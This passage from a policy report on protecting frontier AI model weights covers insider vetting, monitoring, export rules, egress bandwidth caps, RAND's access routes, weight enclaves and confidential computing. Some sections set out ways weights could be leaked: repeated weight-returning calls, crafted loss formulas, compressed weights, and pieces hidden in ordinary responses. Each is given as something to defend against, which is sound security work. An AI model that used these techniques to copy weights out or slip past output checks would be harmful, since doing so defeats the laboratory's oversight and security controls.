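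Controls would also help by making an emergency shutdown less likely. If a shutdown after a security scare cost an AI company the same share of a year's research value as the Los Alamos estimates represent of that laboratory's spending, the company would lose about $600 million to $1.85 billion. Controls that cut the yearly chance of such a shutdown by five percentage points would therefore save an average of $30 million to $93 million a year, or a fifth to three-fifths of the $150 million. That saving depends on choosing the right controls, though, since restrictions on laptops wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's pause in 2026.

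None of these figures includes harm to the public. Nevo points out that companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm when someone compromises an AI system. In his example, a foreign adversary plants a hidden flaw to exploit in wartime, and the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. If a theft would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else another $80 billion, controls that cut the annual risk of theft by 0.5 percentage points would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year for $150 million. But the company's share of that benefit would be only $100 million, so it would have a financial reason to reject the controls.

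Slower research can also cost the public money if it delays products that are worth more to users than they pay. Even if that doubled the cost of the controls to $300 million, the controls would still be worthwhile on these numbers. Any cut between 0.3 and 0.75 points would justify the controls for the public, but not for a company considering only its own finances.

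## What would the controls do to research culture, hiring and dissent?

Of the controls' drawbacks, lost hours are the easiest to measure. Critics also expect the controls to stop researchers from learning from one another, make them feel watched, discourage them from reporting problems and drive away foreign staff. There is little public evidence from AI companies on whether these predictions are right. The best evidence comes from the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which tightened security sharply after 1999, and from studies of monitored workers in other jobs.

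### Los Alamos after 1999

In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom news reports had called a Chinese spy. He had copied a large number of nuclear warhead programs and data to an insecure office computer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he spent months in jail without bail on 59 counts of mishandling secrets and eventually pleaded guilty to one. His offence resembles the one that worries AI companies because he had legitimate access to very valuable files and copied them somewhere less secure.

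In 2000 two hard drives holding nuclear weapons data disappeared from a Los Alamos vault and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. The energy secretary asked two former members of Congress to investigate. Their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), said that this incident, an earlier security case and a recent fire had "devastated morale and productivity". FBI agents had moved into the scientists' offices, prosecutors had questioned their colleagues before a grand jury, and some staff had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. One employee estimated that the emphasis on punishment had cost the laboratory half its computing scientists in three years, though technology companies were also hiring heavily at the time.

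Baker and Hamilton relied on interviews and didn't measure productivity. Most of the harm they described came from criminal investigations and fear of prosecution. They recommended that the laboratory consider more controls, including two-person rules, bar codes on classified disks and stricter procedures for entering vaults. They wanted the scientists to help design the rules, to avoid "self-defeating 'made in Washington' rules". Their report is therefore good evidence against treating every lapse as a possible crime, but weak evidence against locked-down computers.

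The effect on recruitment was easier to see. Before the Lee affair, about half of the ten finalists for Los Alamos's top postdoctoral fellowships were ethnic Chinese, according to a passage by the writer Iris Chang reproduced on a Seton Hall University blog. In February 2000, no Chinese graduate students applied. Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* reported that two scholarly organisations had called on Asian American scientists to boycott federal laboratories.

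Other evidence is less alarming. In June 1999 the director of Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, said that none of its 7,000 employees had quit over the spying allegations, though he was worried about morale. *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001) reported that an inspector general had found no bias against Asian staff at the laboratories, which seemed to contradict a government commission that had collected many complaints of it. But an inspector general can't examine the decisions of people who never applied, and what candidates believe about a laboratory may affect hiring as much as how it treats its staff.

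### How much research has to stay secret?

Research depends on people seeing each other's work, including work they weren't asked to look at. A researcher who hears at lunch that a colleague's training run is behaving oddly may want to open the checkpoint that afternoon. Just-in-time access requires a stated task, and she doesn't have one yet. Most such checks probably find nothing, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will be useful, and the lab would have no record of the discoveries it missed.

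The weapons laboratories faced a similar problem with foreign scientists. In 1998 they received about 6,400 foreign visitors, about 1,800 of them from countries the government considered sensitive. After the Lee affair, officials proposed moratoria on foreign visits. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) argued against sweeping restrictions. The Energy Department's laboratories did only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development, so they depended on work done elsewhere. The committee knew of no espionage study that had traced a loss of classified information to scientific exchange with foreigners, but as a group it hadn't seen the classified assessments, so it couldn't judge how large the risk was.

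Its solution was to define the secrets narrowly, protect them tightly and leave the rest open. It cited microelectronics companies, which discuss the properties of materials freely but guard the designs of particular devices. John Hamre, who led a later commission on the Energy Department's laboratories, made the same argument in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He described small islands of sensitive work in an ocean of unclassified science, and complained that the department had imposed its new rules even on laboratories that did no classified work.

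Administrator-grade controls suit model weights well because a laboratory can restrict who copies the weights without restricting who discusses them. AI companies already withhold much of their research from outsiders, so the exchange of ideas most at stake is among colleagues, and a rule about copying checkpoints leaves most of it unaffected.

Protecting ideas damages exchange much more than protecting checkpoints does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme for protecting algorithmic insights relies on compartments, which limit each piece of research to a named group. At the scheme's second level, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it. At the third, each compartment has its own access list and non-disclosure agreement. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly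 challenging because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

Their fourth level also includes canary traps, false details planted in documents to identify who leaked them. A false detail in a research note could mislead a colleague for weeks before it helped identify a leaker. If a company introduces compartments and checkpoint controls together, its researchers may blame the checkpoint controls when the compartments cut them off from colleagues.

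### Screening thousands of people for a few spies

The most contested security measure at the weapons laboratories was the polygraph. A law of October 1999 expanded the Energy Department's polygraph programme from about 800 employees to 13,000, and another law a year later expanded it to about 20,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Congress requested a scientific review in 2001, partly because some laboratory staff kept objecting.

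*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review, explains why a test that works fairly well on criminal suspects fails when used to screen employees. Suppose 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators, and the test is more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. If examiners set it to catch 16 of the 20, it will also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If they set it more leniently, it will miss most of the violators. The committee concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen federal employees.

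Polygraphs might still deter spies or prompt confessions, but the National Research Council found no direct scientific evidence for this. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with a fake machine they believe is real. It weighed these possible benefits against lower morale, the loss of people with scarce skills, and the danger that officials would relax other precautions around anyone who had passed.

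Administrator-grade controls don't include polygraphs, but the committee wrote that its conclusions apply to any screening method of similar accuracy. That covers background vetting meant to predict disloyalty and software that scores employees for suspicious behaviour. If a company screened 300 people with raw checkpoint access, a method as accurate as the one in the committee's example would flag about 48 honest researchers. The company would then have to investigate them all and risk losing some, or ignore most of the results. A limit on outgoing data avoids this choice because it blocks the transfer without anyone having to judge the researcher's loyalty.

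### What monitoring does to workers

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 63 studies with 70 separate samples of people. It expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
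| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 16 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 34 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 32 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 11 |

Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and on average they performed no better or worse. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11, which means that monitoring accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences in stress between people.

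The studies linking monitoring to rule-breaking offer little reason to think that a monitored researcher is more likely to steal a model. Critics are more likely to quote this link than any other, because it suggests that monitoring provokes the behaviour it should prevent, and workers who take monitoring as a sign of distrust might well retaliate. But only one of the studies took place in a laboratory, and most of the others couldn't separate cause from effect, so the link may exist because companies with more misconduct monitor more. The studies also relied on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues, and counted things like private web browsing during working hours.

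The jobs studied are also very different from AI research. The workplace studies were concentrated in call centres, where work is highly standardised. One laboratory study had undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and one of the few field experiments tracked airline captains' fuel use. A manager can count a call-centre worker's calls, but software can't tell from a researcher's keystrokes whether an idea will work, so monitoring may affect research in ways these studies couldn't detect. Half of the studies also date from 2009 or earlier.

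Evidence on performance is mixed as well. An earlier meta-analysis found a positive relationship between monitoring and performance. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) also found one among 223 employees in China, whether the monitoring aimed to develop staff or to prevent misconduct. A survey of that size from one country doesn't outweigh the larger analysis, but it makes a big loss of performance less likely.

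How a company uses the records seems to matter more. In the analysis by Siegel and colleagues, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback on their work and about zero where it didn't. Monitoring was also associated with much lower job satisfaction where workers had performance targets. Each comparison rests on few studies, but they suggest an easy precaution. Security staff should keep their logs away from the managers who decide on pay and promotion, because researchers have less reason to mind a record of their working hours if they know their boss will never see it.

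### Reporting problems on a monitored computer

Monitoring that catches leaks can also catch people who report dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment after removing a sensitive detail. He also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about its weak protection against foreign theft. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. Neither outsiders nor the colleagues who watched the dispute could be sure which account was right, and that uncertainty may make those colleagues careful about what they write down.

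Los Alamos offers better evidence that fear stops people from reporting, at least for security lapses. Staff told Baker and Hamilton that three or four years earlier officials had encouraged them to report violations, but after the number of reports shot up, the officials started "coming after us". Another employee said that a year before he would have tried to work with the security staff, but now he was scared and wouldn't talk to anyone. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* quoted a laboratory spokesman making the same point. Baker and Hamilton concluded that the threat of prosecution destroys any hope that people will volunteer information about lapses, and recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy.

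An AI company depends on researchers honestly reporting their own mistakes. A researcher who saves a checkpoint in the wrong place or opens a suspicious attachment is best placed to warn the security team. If she expects to lose her job, she may delete the copy and say nothing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining engineer with raw checkpoint access could be among the most closely monitored people in the company and still fall outside that definition.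 California's general whistleblower law covers the engineer, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, so it may not protect a report about a decision that is dangerous but legal.

An anonymous reporting channel also isn't anonymous if the company's software records who opened it. The reporting page should sit outside the monitored systems, where staff can reach it from their own phones, and a team that doesn't investigate leaks should run it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower reporting and protection at their second level, before behavioural monitoring at the third and reviews of publications and social media at the fourth. A company using these levels as its template would depart from it by adopting the surveillance without the whistleblower protection.

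The controls also differ in how much they threaten dissent. The egress limit that RAND suggested, 1 gigabyte a month, would stop a checkpoint but let through about a thousand 20-page memos, without anyone needing to read them. Software that inspects documents and messages for sensitive content would catch such memos but do little to protect the weights. A laboratory that says it is protecting weights therefore has little reason to search its researchers' messages, although it has more reason if it is also protecting ideas.

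### Foreign researchers and technology control plans

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. American law already limits what some of them may see. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's country of nationality.

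In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models altogether.

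Just Security proposes that AI companies adapt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades. These plans set out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions, and cover physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-checks. The article also proposes logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

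Vetting under these plans would depend on access. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also be asked about travel, foreign contacts and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including a review of their finances and continuing checks.

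Questions about business ties could have caught Ding, who was promoting his own company in Beijing while he worked at Google. Such questions are fairer than a ban by nationality because they concern conduct. But a researcher with parents in Shanghai will travel there regularly and speak to Chinese nationals every week, so questions about foreign contacts will flag her even though she has done nothing unusual. An American colleague with secret debts may not be flagged. Unless reviewers treat family contact as normal, screening for foreign contacts will have much the same effect as screening by origin.

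Export law makes it harder for companies to avoid excluding some foreign researchers. The licence exceptions for nationals of partner countries don't extend to China, which trains more elite AI researchers than any other foreign country. A company has to apply for a licence for each Chinese national and keep that person off the controlled work until the government decides. The government's policy is to refuse these licences for military technology. Just Security expects companies to exclude Chinese nationals from some work, such as tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but not from work on models in general.

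Screening delays alone can cause institutions to lose people. After the Lee affair, the Energy Department ordered Feng Gai, a protein scientist at Los Alamos, to stay at home while the laboratory set up a new screening system for foreigners. The University of Pennsylvania hired him while he waited, according to the Seton Hall University blog. An AI researcher waiting months for a licence could also leave, and rivals abroad would be glad to hire them. Companies could reduce the damage by applying for the licence before the researcher starts and by offering worthwhile work that doesn't need one.

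### What state law allows

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports that employers buy from outside firms. The employer must describe the inquiry in writing, get the person's written consent and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate it describes.

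Just Security suggests two solutions. Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs, or the government could do the checks, keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. Either would make vetting easier, but people wrongly flagged would lose the protection that matters most to them, the chance to see the report and respond to it. If screening produces dozens of false alarms for each real threat, many of the people it flags will have an innocent explanation and no way to offer it. An independent reviewer with access to the full file would be a reasonable substitute, and any new law should require one.

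Security experts are also unsure about the law. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protection against the most capable states, calls for stricter vetting and monitoring of people with more access, but warns that companies may need the government's help to do enough. *Open Questions*, which accompanies a first draft of the standard, leaves unresolved whether monitoring is feasible in "high-restriction states", citing privacy laws in California and Illinois. It also leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in offices abroad to an equivalent standard.

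The Illinois law covers biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. It affects the biometric locks that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for high-risk areas, but hardly affects a record of who opened a checkpoint. California's privacy act gives employees rights over the personal information their employer holds, including a right to know what it collects. Neither law looks like a serious obstacle to capping outgoing data or logging checkpoint access. Monitoring people's bodies, contacts and private lives raises more difficulties than monitoring files.

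### Would the same rules for everyone protect honest staff?

Supporters of access-based controls can answer several of these objections. If the rules depend on what an account can access, a Chinese engineer and an American one with the same access use the same type of workstation and are logged in the same way, and nobody has to decide who looks suspicious. The rules may also protect honest people from suspicion and threats.

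Baker and Hamilton couldn't establish where the missing hard drives had been for more than five weeks, or whether they had ever left the copy room. With a reliable record of who had handled them, investigators might have questioned a few people instead of frightening a whole division. A log of every checkpoint copy could likewise clear most of a research team within an hour of a suspected theft, but only if the log is complete and the company uses it to narrow its inquiry before questioning anyone.

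The argument that controls protect researchers from threats is plausible, though no public case at an AI company tests it. An intelligence service that threatens a researcher's relatives gains little if the researcher's account can't send a checkpoint out without a colleague's approval, and the researcher can truthfully say so. But it could still demand ideas, a colleague's password or a small change to some training code. A separate tier for people with raw access to checkpoints also gives the service a shorter list of targets, so a company should keep that list confidential, even from most of its staff.

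Rules that apply equally to everyone can still be enforced unequally. The polygraph programme at the weapons laboratories also selected people by their access to secrets, and scientists there still opposed it. The same rules may determine who gets a workstation, but an analyst still chooses which alerts to pursue, and may look harder at a file transfer by someone with family in Beijing. A company can check for this bias by comparing how often it investigates staff of different nationalities after the same kind of alert. It can also hide names and nationalities from analysts until they have decided whether to investigate an alert further.

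## Could laboratories remove raw access instead of restricting researchers?

A laboratory could let researchers run, train and study a model without letting them read its weight files. Neither a dishonest researcher nor an attacker on a hijacked laptop could then simply copy a checkpoint, and only the few people who look after the weights would need administrator-grade controls. Secure workstations, approvals and monitoring are meant to make raw access safer, but they leave researchers able to read the weights.

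Under RAND's 2024 SL3 benchmark, even authorised users can't read any copy of the weights directly and have to work through a hardened interface.

In May 2025, laboratories were some way from removing raw access. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the group that later published the SL5 standard, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Her informal estimate was that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and she expected companies to move the weights back into data centres. Until they do, an interface protects very little, since a thief can ignore it and take the copy on the laptop.

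### Three routes to the weights

RAND describes three kinds of access that would meet its SL3 condition, though it lets a company's security team reject some or add others. Every way of reaching any copy of the weights must fit at least one of them.

| Route | What the researcher can do | What keeps the weights in | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Call functions that the security team has certified, such as answering a prompt or running a training step | The functions return too little to rebuild the weights | Anyone for text queries; trusted researchers for training |
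| Capped output | Run any code on a server that holds the weights | A limit on how much data leaves the server | At most 100 people |
| Isolated network | Run any code and see any output, inside a closed room | No outside connections, and no storage devices in or out | At most 50 people |

A separate limit allows only 20 people to make copies of the weights.

Reviewed functions suit routine work such as fine-tuning. A researcher would use the two functions described earlier, one running the model forwards and the other working backwards from the error. The researcher's own code defines the error, while the weights stay behind the interface. But neither function returns anything from the middle of the model, so anyone who wants to examine that part needs another function, which the security team must also review.

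Reviewing these functions is hard. One of RAND's examples of a leak is a function that returns a single weight, which a program can call repeatedly. A 1 TB model that stores each weight in two bytes has 500 billion weights. At a thousand calls a second, copying them all would take about 16 years, but if the function returned a thousand weights per call, it would take less than six days. Another example is a function that lets the researcher supply the loss, the formula that scores the model's errors. If the formula can read the weights, an engineer can write one whose score is the value of a weight. Reviewers will sometimes miss tricks like these, so reviewed functions also need an egress limit.

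A cap on output holds whatever the researcher's code does, so nobody has to understand the code. RAND describes a server with two connections, one that only lets code and data in and another that lets results out at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. This suits unplanned experiments, such as testing a method that a researcher has just rewritten.

The isolated network gives the most freedom. Engineers can do anything with the weights, but only in a room where the computers have no network connection and no working USB or Bluetooth. Security then depends mostly on door searches to stop electronic devices from entering or leaving, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. RAND calls the approach promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale than the others.

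The isolated room also relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. That assumption is safe for weights but not for ideas, so none of the three routes would stop a researcher from describing a new training method to a rival.

### What a gigabyte a month adds up to

The protection from an output cap depends on its size. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month and limiting the number of accounts with this quota, for example to 50. It also suggests limiting total output, for example to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. The table applies these figures to a 1 TB model. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the full size.

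| Who is taking data out | Rate | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take a useful tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher using the full quota | 1 GB a month | 1,000 months (83 years) | 100 months (8 years) |
| 50 accounts together | 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| Everyone, under a total of 1 percent a year | 10 GB a year | 100 years | 10 years |

The personal quota works well against one thief but badly against someone who can use all 50 accounts, which together may send out 600 GB a year. That is 60 percent of the weights, or 60 times the suggested total of 1 percent. Even one researcher's 12 GB a year exceeds that total. The quota and the total are consistent only for a model of at least 60 TB. The server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour would send out about 3.5 GB a year, well within the total, so the inconsistency comes from the personal quota.

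Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker doesn't need their cooperation if they all run the same compromised software. A malicious package like the one that spread with PyTorch could use half of every researcher's quota and take the useful tenth in four months. Each researcher would notice only that their quota was running out early.

A laboratory should therefore set the total first and then divide it up. Ten gigabytes a year among 50 accounts comes to about 17 MB a month each. That is enough for 170 charts of 100 kilobytes, or roughly 4,000 model responses of a thousand tokens as plain text, but not for a remote desktop. A session that sends the screen at 1 megabit per second would use up even the full gigabyte in a little over two hours, so researchers would have to work through a text terminal. Instead of dividing the total equally, the laboratory could give everyone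 a small allowance and have a second person approve requests for more. An approver can judge a request for 500 MB of output far better than a request to load a checkpoint, and would receive far fewer output requests.

How strict the total needs to be depends on the threat. RAND supports the quota partly because a long delay makes a theft less useful. That is true if the company fears a rival, since few customers would want an eight-year-old model. It is less true if the company fears that somebody will use the model to do serious harm, because, as Nevo argued, the age of the weights then matters much less.

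### Debugging and interpretability

RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability software fits none of the three routes. A researcher typically loads the model in an interactive session and looks at whatever seems interesting. The same software could run on a server with capped output or in an isolated room, since both allow arbitrary code. But RAND also wants any code that touches the weights to use as little outside software as possible, and research tools tend to depend on a lot of it.

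Handling the data would be the harder adjustment. Suppose a model's activations at one layer are 10,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each. Recording them for 3,000 arithmetic questions of 50 tokens produces 3 GB for that layer alone. Exporting it would use three months of the larger quota, or 15 years of the 17 MB allowance. The activations therefore have to stay with the weights, as do the accelerators, storage and plotting tools needed to analyse them, and only the results can leave. A researcher could still answer most of the same questions, but when a chart showed something odd, she would have to run another job on the server instead of opening the data on her laptop.

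Public work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have done more to reduce and check what leaves a protected system than to produce interpretability tools that work inside one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* places interpretability inside its protected areas, but lists as an open question whether its strictest checks on running code are feasible for that work.

### Egress limits in use

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. If unusual traffic suggests that someone is taking the weights, its security systems can block it. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before being detected. It did not disclose the current limit. Anthropic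 said that the controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and that protection against more sophisticated insiders still needed work. It also reported that setting the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive. The disagreement may partly reflect differences in how much legitimate data has to leave. If a model writes a trillion tokens a day for customers, that is about 4 TB of plain text, or four times the size of a 1 TB model, so no company-wide daily cap could let the text through and still stop a checkpoint. A research cluster that sends out only charts and short logs doesn't have this problem.

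Compression can narrow the gap for the servers that answer customers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) studied how far text written by a language model can be compressed. In the basic method, the sender and receiver run the same small model to predict each next token. Tokens with a high predicted probability take very few bits to send, and the receiver recovers the text exactly. Ordinary compression reduces text to about a third of its size, while this method reduces familiar kinds of text to about a tenth. Asking a model to rewrite the answer concisely first reduces it to about 3 percent, but changes the wording. Weights don't shrink nearly as much, so a defender who compresses outgoing text can lower the cap without blocking customers' answers.

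In the trillion-token example, compression to a tenth still leaves 400 GB of text a day, four times the size of the useful part of the model. Compression helps when the company caps each group of machines separately. If 1,000 groups share the work equally, each needs to send 4 GB of plain text a day, or 400 MB if compressed. An attacker who controlled one group and used its whole allowance would need 25 days to take the useful 100 GB under a 4 GB cap and 250 days under a 400 MB cap. The longer period gives the company a much better chance of finding the intruder.

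Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model sends ten yes-or-no questions to a larger one and uses the replies to revise its own answer. The ten one-bit replies closed between 23 and 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks, and between 7 and 38 percent on harder ones. Some of that improvement came from the small model revising its answer without the larger model's help. On a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23 percent of the answers that only a stronger model had got right, compared with 19 percent when it answered its own questions. The method would not help a researcher who needs the large model's exact output.

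Attackers can compress weights too, so a company has to base its upload limits on the size of the smallest version of the model that a thief would want. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still lists upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in responses that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this threat by checking the model's output. It also recommends letting messages leave a server only in reply to incoming requests. A thief who had compromised the server would then have to keep sending requests to get the data out, and the company could count those requests and trace them to an account.

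### Weight enclaves

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still a preliminary draft, goes furthest in removing raw access. It describes a network with no outside connections that contains smaller isolated areas, called weight enclaves, for the most sensitive models. Work that needs direct access to the weights must happen inside an enclave, including training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research that examines a model's internal mechanisms. Other work stays outside the enclaves, including experiments that AI models design and run themselves.

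Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and the standard bans interactive coding there. A researcher would write a program outside, perhaps trying it on a less sensitive model, then submit it for testing and signing. The signed program would run in the enclave and return a small result. This is much stricter than RAND's capped-output option, which lets an approved researcher run anything. If testing and signing took four hours, a researcher who normally completes an experiment every 24 minutes would spend about 91 percent of each cycle waiting. A laboratory could avoid much of this delay by signing general tools, such as one that records activations at any layer the researcher names. Only new kinds of analysis would then need review.

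The enclave's outgoing connection has a physical bandwidth limit. Hardware sets it, so an attacker who controls every computer inside still can't raise it. The draft suggests several ways to leave room for legitimate results:

- Software inside the enclave can remove the model's reasoning text and send only its final answers.
- It can combine the results of many runs before sending them.
- The model can send out a short plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out.

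The draft lists how low the limit should be as an open question. The nearest published figure is from RAND, which suggests that at SL4, hardware should limit all connections combined to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but says this needs more research. This approach assumes that the model is much larger than the results that have to leave, and the standard asks for other controls where it isn't.

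Each enclave has to fit in one building, and larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. The drafters acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. They aim to make SL5 achievable for laboratories by 2028 or 2029, but laboratories have yet to test the full design. A laboratory worried mainly about its own staff could adopt the bandwidth limit now and leave the rest until the threat justified it.

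### Confidential computing on accelerators

An interface or an enclave keeps researchers away from the weights, but the people who run the machines can usually still read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. In the form that RAND and the SL5 drafters want, it would work roughly like this:

1. The accelerator proves, with a key built in during manufacture, that it is genuine and is running approved software.
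2. The laboratory sends it the weights in encrypted form.
3. The accelerator decrypts them inside its own protected memory, which the rest of the computer can't read.
4. It runs only signed code and sends out only the model's response.

A cluster administrator with full control of the server would then see only encrypted data. RAND found overwhelming agreement in 2024 that this was the strategic next step in protecting weights, though the technology wasn't yet ready for production.

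Two years later, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* still listed serious gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so the accelerator can't enforce them alone. Manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks, which RAND had listed among its SL4 conditions. A laboratory would expect a state attacker to have access to the machine room.

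Even with signed code, an attacker may be able to take the weights by combining approved operations that are harmless in ordinary use. For example, one operation might copy part of the weights into working memory, and another might then send out the contents of working memory. The SL5 draft suggests having the accelerator accept only approved sequences of operations, or merging operations into larger blocks that are checked as a whole, but it is uncertain whether either would work for training and interpretability. New hardware features also take years, because chip makers have to include them before they finish a design. For the next few years, egress limits will therefore have to provide much of the protection that the chips can't.

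### Who still needs an administrator's controls?

Taking raw access away from researchers gives more power to the smaller group that writes the interface, signs the programs, holds the encryption keys, sets the egress limit, approves copies and searches people leaving the isolated room. An engineer who can edit the interface can make it return the weights by adding one line. Because this group controls how everyone else reaches the most valuable files, its members belong in tier zero even if their job title is researcher.

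Administrator-grade controls suit the people who maintain the interface much better than they suit researchers. The interface might change only a few times a week, so a colleague has time to read each change properly. At SL3, RAND would require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way around the rule, and would give nobody permanent access. At SL4, it would add a delay of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, so that an attacker who had hijacked several employees' computers couldn't propose and approve one overnight. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at least one person from its most heavily vetted group to take part in authorising any operation on the weights.

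The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If a laboratory can be 99.9 percent confident that each person won't steal the weights, the chance of at least one theft falls from about one in four with 300 people to about 2 percent with only the 20 who may make copies. Adding the 50 who may use the isolated room raises it to about 7 percent, if the two groups don't overlap and the searches at the door never stop a theft.

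The smaller group that keeps raw access is also a more obvious target, and a flaw in the interface would expose the weights to everyone who uses it. RAND therefore recommends that skilled attackers constantly test the interface, including an outside team given an employee's credentials and access to the code. A laboratory should spend at least as much on securing the interface as on securing its researchers' laptops.

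Researchers would still need some protection of their own. An attacker on a researcher's laptop could query an unreleased model, use up the output quota and submit training jobs. Ordinary managed laptops and separate accounts would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest researcher from poisoning training data.

Raw access is most likely to return through emergencies. If a training run fails at 3 a.m. and the interface doesn't show why, the engineer on call will want direct access to the weights. A laboratory needs an emergency route that requires a second person, expires within hours and keeps the egress limit in place. The laboratory should also track how often engineers use this route. If they need it every week, the interface lacks a function they need, and the security team should build it.

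## How do security standards and AI developers classify researchers today?

A laboratory that moves most of its researchers to a hardened interface must still decide who counts as a privileged user, and what that means for the person's vetting, permissions and computer. Standards bodies and governments have written rules on all of these, but the rules differ on who is privileged. Vetting rules are mostly based on access, so they group a researcher who can read a checkpoint with administrators. Rules about computers mostly depend on the person's job and usually treat the researcher as an ordinary user. Developers have published much less, and they seldom discuss researchers as a group.

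### Five tiers in the SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would have a company assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the position gives to the company's most sensitive models and the infrastructure that protects them. Two research scientists could therefore be several levels apart. The company would review each position once a year and whenever its duties or access change significantly.

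| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Background disclosure form; rescreening every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard non-disclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | The same form | The same | The same |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Closer than at SenL-2 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
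| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Closer again | Also to follow two-person rules and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | The form and interviews; rescreening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of what they do on the most restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

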